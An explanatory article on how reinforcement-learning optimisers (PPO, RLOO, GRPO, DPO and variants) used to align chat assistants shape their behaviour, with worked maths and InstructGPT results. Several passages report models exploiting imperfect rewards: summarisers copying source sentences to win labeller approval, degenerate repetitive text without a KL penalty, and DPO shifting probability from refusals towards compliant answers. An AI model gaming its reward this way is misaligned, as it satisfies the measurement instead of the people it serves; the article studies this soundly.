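# Reinforcement learning in the alignment of chat assistants: what the choice of optimiser does to their behaviour

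## How a chat assistant is trained, and where reinforcement learning enters

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers build them in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. During post-training, developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that received higher rewards. The rule that converts rewards into changes to the model is the *optimiser*. Developers can choose from several optimisers, and researchers disagree about how much the choice affects an assistant's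 behaviour.

### What pretraining leaves undone

A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is therefore a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

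Pretraining does not make the model an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives examples of what goes wrong with GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. Asked to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. Asked what a certain list was for in a piece of Python code, it produced four multiple-choice options with no answer. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a web page, the first of a page of writing exercises and the second of an exam. The team chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not hand-pick the outputs, and GPT-3 does answer the coding question about half the time. The pretrained model already has much of the ability it needs, and a carefully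 built prompt brings out some of it. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned.

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers continue training the model on those responses with the same next-token rule. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. This small dataset suited their purpose better than much larger public ones. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, the resulting models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT baseline.

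Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, list three limits of imitation. The imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones. And when the model generates text, each token builds on the tokens it has already produced, so it can end up in situations that no demonstration covered.

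### From comparisons to a reward

Judging a response is usually easier than writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about an hour of human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. Their judges watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Such comparisons have proved more practical than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labellers to rate text from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed.

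For a chat assistant, labellers see several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Their recorded choices are the *preference data*. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

A *reward model* then turns the comparisons into a score for any response. It is typically a language model whose final layer now puts out one number, $r(x,y)$, in place of token probabilities. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired contests:

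$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the model.

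The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward of 4 means nothing without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. It also uses a single scale for everybody, so it can represent two camps with opposite tastes only as a near tie. The contractors at OpenAI agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the scores carried over to new people, and found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%.

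### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply look for the policy with the highest average score. In practice nearly everyone in this line of work subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

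$D$ is the collection of prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken in the first term over prompts from $D$ and over responses that the policy $\pi$ itself generates. The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

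$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for this divergence. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $\beta \times \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model but weakens optimisation.

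The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in, reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for positive sentiment as scored by a classifier, and it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses.

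For a given reward and a given $\beta$, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues also use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores one point higher, the higher-scoring response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

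This formula does not depend on the optimiser. Any method that reached the maximum would produce the same policy, so optimisers can lead to different policies only when they fall short of it, as they do in real runs. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward, and after two million sampled continuations their policy was still well below it. Longer training closed most of the gap.

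### How reinforcement learning reached language models

SFT has a target text to imitate. At this later stage there is no target, only a score for whatever the policy happened to write, and the training rule has to work from that. The oldest rule of this kind still in use is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. If one treats a whole response as a single action, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

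where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size, $R$ for the reward (here with the KL charge already taken off) and $b$ for a baseline, such as the average reward. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more probable. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on RLHF, reads the product as the answer to two questions at once: which action was it, and how good was it? A response that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls below it becomes less likely. The difference $R - b$ is an estimate of the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and removes a lot of noise.

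Besides being noisy, REINFORCE can take an oversized step that ruins the policy, which then generates its own bad training data. John Schulman and colleagues addressed this second problem in 2015 with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update may move the policy. In 2017 they introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the training objective. They developed both methods for games and simulated robots, where the environment supplies the reward.

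Christiano and colleagues replaced that supplied reward with one learned from people. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the true score, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They also collected comparisons throughout training, which kept the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. They write that once the reward model exists, one can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". They used TRPO for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari.

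Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text, using PPO and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The approach needed little data to change the style of text. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. It worked less well for summaries. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and on one dataset labellers preferred these copies to human-written summaries in 96% of cases. Copied sentences are accurate, and labellers could check for copying quickly. The team concluded that the labellers had not rewarded the quality the researchers had in mind.

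Stiennon and colleagues repeated the summarisation work with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

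### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same steps to prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's interface. They ran SFT, trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts with $\beta = 0.02$. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The largest PPO run took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining took.

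In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a helpful prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should rest only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT wrote about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and more when prompted to be biased. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

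There was also a cost, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Scores fell on several public benchmarks of reading and reasoning. The remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates, and the model that OpenAI named InstructGPT is the version with this mix. These are the results at 175 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
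| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (few-shot, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (few-shot, F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (few-shot, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (zero-shot, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Reinforcement learning seems roughly to account for the losses in the PPO column on SQuADv2 and QuAC, but on DROP, imitation alone had already caused most of the loss. The columns are not an exact before-and-after comparison, because the PPO runs started from a separate SFT run that included some pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues also tried keeping the model closer to its starting point by raising $\beta$ up to a hundredfold on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward dropped sharply and the benchmark losses remained.

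OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it by much the same method on conversations.

### Reward, optimiser and strength

A developer can choose separately what to reward, which optimiser to use, and how hard to apply it. People often say that "RLHF" made a model polite, evasive or sycophantic (given to flattering the user at the expense of truth) without distinguishing between these choices.

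The term "reward" here covers the labellers, their instructions, the prompts and the reward model. Early experiments show its influence. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train two models, one on human judgements of cheerfulness and the other on a classifier of product reviews, and labellers preferred the first in 77% of contexts. The same team also introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the instructions had told labellers to give such text very low ratings. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

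The optimiser is PPO or an alternative such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which does not use a learned baseline, or DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The early papers provide little evidence about how the choice of optimiser affects behaviour. InstructGPT beat the SFT model, but it had also received the comparison data, so we cannot tell from this result what PPO contributed beyond the information in those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues name other algorithms that might do better with the same data.

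The strength of optimisation depends on $\beta$, the number of updates and the size of each, and it is hard to hold fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL. Two optimisers compared at equal $\beta$ may therefore differ in strength. This flaw is common, and it can make an optimiser look safer only because it has changed the model less.

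### Three positions on what matters

Some practitioners hold that the choice of optimiser itself affects a model's behaviour. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning corrects a model's small flaws and improves particular behaviours without reducing its general abilities, and that simpler methods do this less well. He concedes that the benefit is hard to measure. If he is right, two models trained with different optimisers should behave differently even if they learned from the same preferences and are the same distance from the reference model.

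The opposing view is that reward and data determine nearly all of an assistant's behaviour, and that the choice of optimiser is a matter of cost and convenience. Christiano and colleagues' remark about using any suitable algorithm is consistent with this view, as is the formula for the best policy, which contains only the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. If the view is right, switching optimisers at equal optimisation strength should have little effect on behaviour compared with the large effect of changing the preference data.

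A third group objects to the goal that PPO and DPO share, so showing that one optimiser is better would do little to change their minds. Some of them think human preferences are the wrong target. Others doubt that good behaviour in a chat window is strong evidence of how a more capable system would behave elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group of paid labellers and researchers, and that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argue that working on present models shows which techniques work and which fail, and that several proposals for aligning stronger systems use RLHF as a component.

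## How PPO, GRPO and DPO change a model

Every optimiser in this section finds the direction in parameter space that would make a response more probable, then moves the parameters some distance forwards or backwards along it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, calls this distance the gradient coefficient and writes SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of one formula. The versions differ in who wrote the responses, where the reward comes from, and how the algorithm turns the reward into a coefficient. SFT's coefficient is always 1, so it can make a demonstrated response more probable but cannot directly make a bad one less probable.

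Lambert credits reinforcement learning with benefits that simpler methods lack, but he expects the choice among reinforcement learning algorithms to matter less. He writes that in most RLHF projects the quality of the data and of the reward matters most, and the algorithm mainly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort. Some of the details below fit that description, but others change which responses the model learns to give.

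### From the policy gradient to RLOO

A reward model scores finished text, and the text comes from random draws of tokens. A small change in one parameter shifts the odds of each draw but leaves the score of any given text as it was, so the score itself offers nothing to differentiate. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the odds. For a single prompt $x$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y) \;=\; \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

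The last step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ to turn a sum over every possible text into an average over the policy's responses, which a developer can estimate from a few samples. The quantity in brackets is the REINFORCE update without its baseline.

Suppose two answers to a prompt score 10 and 11. Without a baseline, both coefficients are large and positive, so whichever answer the policy samples becomes more probable, and the policy comes to favour the better one only over many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the coefficients are −0.5 and +0.5, and every update favours the better answer. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. This holds only if the baseline does not depend on which response the policy sampled.

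The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a coefficient on the response's log-probability applies equally to every token. If an answer with three sound paragraphs and one invented citation scores above the baseline, the update makes the invented citation more probable too. The effect of invented citations on the reward becomes apparent only across many responses with and without them.

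REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) keeps this scheme and improves the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for it as a replacement for PPO in RLHF. The policy writes $k$ responses to each prompt (they used two or four), a reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the KL charge. The baseline for each response is then the average reward of the others:

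$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

This baseline adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt. If every response to a hard question scores badly, the baseline is low, and a mediocre answer can still have a positive advantage. The baseline for each response leaves out that response's own reward, so it is independent of the response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the estimate as unbiased for this reason. RLOO needs three models in memory: the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

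### PPO

REINFORCE and RLOO use each batch of responses for one update and then throw it away. PPO reuses the batch, typically for two to four gradient steps in language-model training, according to Lambert. After the first of these steps the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so PPO weights each token by how much its probability has changed since then:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

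Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time of sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had found that repeated steps on the same batch often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy was to maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

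where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, four cases show how the formula behaves:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | probability falls |
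| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | probability rises |

In the first row, the token was better than expected and is already 30% more probable than at sampling time. Small changes to the parameters leave the term at 1.2, so its gradient is zero and it no longer pushes the token's probability up. In the second row, the token was worse than expected, but the policy has made it 30% more probable. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update can lower the token's probability. PPO therefore removes the gradient only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the rewarded direction.

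*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the clip only approximates TRPO's limit on each update. The clip removes the incentive to push a token's ratio past 1.2, but updates to other tokens can still carry it past that value.

PPO also differs from RLOO in where the advantage comes from. It trains a value model, or *critic*, which forecasts at each token how much reward is still to come. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, and every token, including the last, pays its own share of the KL charge. With $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ after that charge, and $V_t$ for the critic's forecast just before the token, PPO computes

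$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the critic's forecasts. Suppose a three-token response ends with a reward of 1, and the critic forecasts 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.9 before the third. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages at $\lambda = 0$ are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The second token gets most of the credit because the forecast jumped after it. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the forecast, which gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. At 0.95, a common setting for language models, the advantages are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.10.

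In principle, the critic could penalise an invented citation in an answer without penalising the sound paragraphs. This requires an accurate critic, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that a critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. The critic is also usually about as large as the policy. With the reference model and the reward model, that makes four large networks in memory, two of which (the policy and the critic) are being trained at the same time.

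PPO compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself. The clip uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with every batch, so the clip limits how fast the policy changes. The KL penalty uses the frozen reference model and limits how far the policy moves in total. With the clip alone, many small updates could still take the policy arbitrarily far from the reference model.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robots, using policies that started from random parameters. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty gave 0.74 at best. But when Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models of about 7 billion parameters, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing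 it did not hurt performance. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the critic, and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. They attribute these results to pretraining and SFT, which have already concentrated the policy on a few plausible tokens at each step, making updates much less erratic than in robotics.

If this carries over to larger models, the clip can explain little of how an assistant behaves, because it seldom takes effect. But it takes effect more often when developers run PPO with more steps on each batch, because the ratios then drift further from 1.

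### GRPO

GRPO drops the critic and keeps the clip. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses. A reward model or a checking program scores them, and the advantage of each response is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_R$ is their standard deviation. Every token in response $i$ gets this same advantage. The objective averages PPO's clipped term over the tokens of each response, subtracts a KL penalty, and then averages over the group:

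$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, with $\beta = 0.04$, on about 144,000 mathematics questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO usually needs more samples per prompt than other methods because the other responses are its only standard of comparison.

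In the run that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek made a single update after each round of sampling. The ratio of new to old token probabilities was exactly 1 for every token at that update, so clipping, PPO's best-known feature, had no effect. The algorithm therefore worked as REINFORCE with a group baseline.

GRPO needs no reward model when a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding, but it does need one otherwise, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes it as a method that needs none. DeepSeek trained a reward model for its original experiments, and Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real chats with a reward model trained on human preferences. When a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, the policy is the only large network in memory. *Implicit Hierarchical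 GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty. Lambert justifies omitting it on the grounds that a policy has less to exploit in a reliable check than in a learned reward.

GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *DeepSeekMath* reports that when the model answered a question many times, its most frequent answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. GRPO seems to have increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce, without adding new ones. DeepSeek suspects that this was partly because it trained on questions from the SFT stage and used plain sampling.

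### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The following table compares the advantages that GRPO and RLOO assign to four responses:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.67, +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.013, +0.013, −0.013, −0.013 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
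| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row the four responses are almost equally good, but GRPO pushes the model as hard as it does when two are right and two are wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant much smaller than 0.01 barely changes this row.

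GRPO's loss of scale matters more for chat than for mathematics, where a check that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce a gap of 0.02. Learned reward models often produce gaps that small, and many of them are noise or reflect a trivial feature of style. GRPO gives them the same weight as a real difference in quality.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the meaning of $\beta$. In RLOO and PPO, $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence. GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation but leaves the KL penalty as it was, so the strength of the penalty in the original reward units varies from prompt to prompt. The same $\beta$ is fifty times weaker for the group in the second row than for the group in the first. Experiments that use the same $\beta$ for GRPO and PPO therefore don't apply the same strength of optimisation to both.

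GRPO reinforces a correct response more strongly when few others in its group are correct. If only one response in DeepSeek's groups of 64 was right, its advantage was about +7.9, compared with +1 when half were right. This helps a model learn from a lucky solution to a hard problem, but it reinforces a response just as strongly when its single high score comes from an error in the reward model.

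### How averaging over tokens affects length

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO's objective turns a sum over tokens into an average, which divides a response's advantage by its length. For example, if two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets a coefficient of −0.01 and each token of the long answer gets −0.0025. The policy therefore moves away from the short answer four times as strongly. Among correct answers, it moves more strongly towards the short one. Over many updates, wrong answers get longer.

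This bias comes from the loss and would appear even if the reward did not depend on length, so it adds to any preference for long answers that the reward model learned from labellers. In chat, it weakens the penalty on long answers that score below their group's average. Liu and colleagues described the problem in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Lambert observes that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

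PPO can have this bias too. *DeepSeekMath* writes PPO's objective with the same factor, and whether a given PPO run has the bias depends on how the program averages over tokens. Papers that report "PPO" or "GRPO" without this detail omit something that can affect the length of a model's answers.

### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Several later algorithms keep GRPO's group comparison and change other parts. DAPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a token counts equally whether its response is long or short. It discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, because their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. It also raises the upper limit of the clip. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 2% is no longer pushed up once it reaches 2.4%, while a token at 80% can climb to 96%.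 The usual limit therefore holds back rare tokens much more in absolute terms, and raising it gives unusual continuations more room to grow.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a bad response of 100 tokens has become five times as probable since sampling and the rest haven't changed, GRPO gives that token five times the weight of the others, because its clip doesn't limit high ratios in bad responses. GSPO gives all 100 tokens the same weight, $5^{1/100}$, or about 1.016. Its clip also keeps or drops the response as a whole, which suits a reward given for the whole response.

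If PPO clips ratios above 1.2, a good token with a ratio of 1.3 contributes no gradient. CISPO keeps that token's contribution by capping the ratio at 1.2 and using it as a constant weight on the ordinary policy gradient. Developers can set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, which Lambert says encourages exploration.

DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all respond to problems in long reasoning runs, where answers can run to thousands of tokens and developers reuse batches. A chat model that writes a few hundred tokens and is trained with one or two steps per batch has less to gain from GSPO and CISPO, but DAPO's length correction still applies to it in full.

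### DPO

Direct preference optimisation involves no sampling during training and no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the best policy under a given reward and $\beta$, and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is then

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

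The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. What remains is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy in the place of the reward model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training needs pairs of responses and the labeller's choice between them. For each pair, the program computes the probability of both responses under the policy and the reference model, and from these the two log-ratios (the logarithms in the formula for $\hat{r}$). It then adjusts the policy to raise the chosen response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's. Before the first step, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The chosen response is about 7.4 times as probable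 as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.474.

The coefficient on the chosen response is $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, and the coefficient on the rejected response is the same with a minus sign. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the weight of a pair is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. At a margin of $-0.5$, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, the weight is 0.62. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. However, labellers often disagree, so the weighting also emphasises some pairs that the policy keeps getting wrong because the recorded choice was a mistake.

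When $\beta$ is small, DPO must change probabilities a lot to reach a given margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios.

| Optimiser | Responses it learns from | Standard of comparison | Large models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | fresh samples | average reward of the other samples | policy, reference, reward model |
| PPO | fresh samples, reused for a few steps | critic's forecast at each token | policy, reference, reward model, critic |
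| GRPO | fresh samples in larger groups | group average, divided by the standard deviation | policy, reference, reward model (the last two optional) |
| DPO | usually a fixed set of pairs | the other response in the pair | policy, reference |

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one have the same gap of 5 as +2 and −3, and therefore the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474. But with −1 and −6, the probability of the chosen response has fallen to 37% of what it was before training. Razin and colleagues named this effect *likelihood displacement* in 2024.

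Training can make the chosen response less likely because all responses share the same parameters. An update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of similar texts, often including the chosen response. If the two responses are nearly identical, this decrease can easily outweigh the increase that the update would otherwise give the chosen response.

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the chosen response rises to about 15%. With −1 and −6, the two responses together fall from 3% to about 0.7%, and the other 2.3 percentage points move to responses outside the pair. If both responses in the pair were refusals of a dangerous request and the labeller preferred the more courteous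 one, some of that probability could move to answers that comply, and the loss would still fall.

PPO, RLOO and GRPO can also shift probability onto unintended responses, but they keep sampling from the current policy. Once an unintended response becomes common, it appears in the samples and the reward model scores it. If the score is low, the next updates make the response less likely again. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this check. The check can fail, though, if the reward model scores unfamiliar text inaccurately.

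DPO also treats length differently from GRPO, because it sums log-ratios over tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. If every token of a 400-token response becomes 1% more probable, the response gains a log-ratio of about 4, while a 50-token response gains only 0.5. When the chosen response is long, small changes to many tokens are therefore enough to widen the gap between it and the rejected response. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of preference data with several methods, and the average response was 104 tokens long after DPO, about 60 after RLOO and 16 after PPO. These differences can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the runs may have ended at different distances from the reference model, and an average of 16 tokens suggests that PPO was poorly tuned.

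### KTO, SimPO and ORPO

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) is one of three methods related to DPO that often appear in comparisons of optimisers. It learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs of responses. Its loss draws on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, so it doesn't need a reference model. Averaging removes the advantage that a long response gets from adding up many tokens. SimPO also requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

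ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the rejected response is too likely relative to the chosen one. It combines imitation and preference learning in one stage and also uses no reference model.

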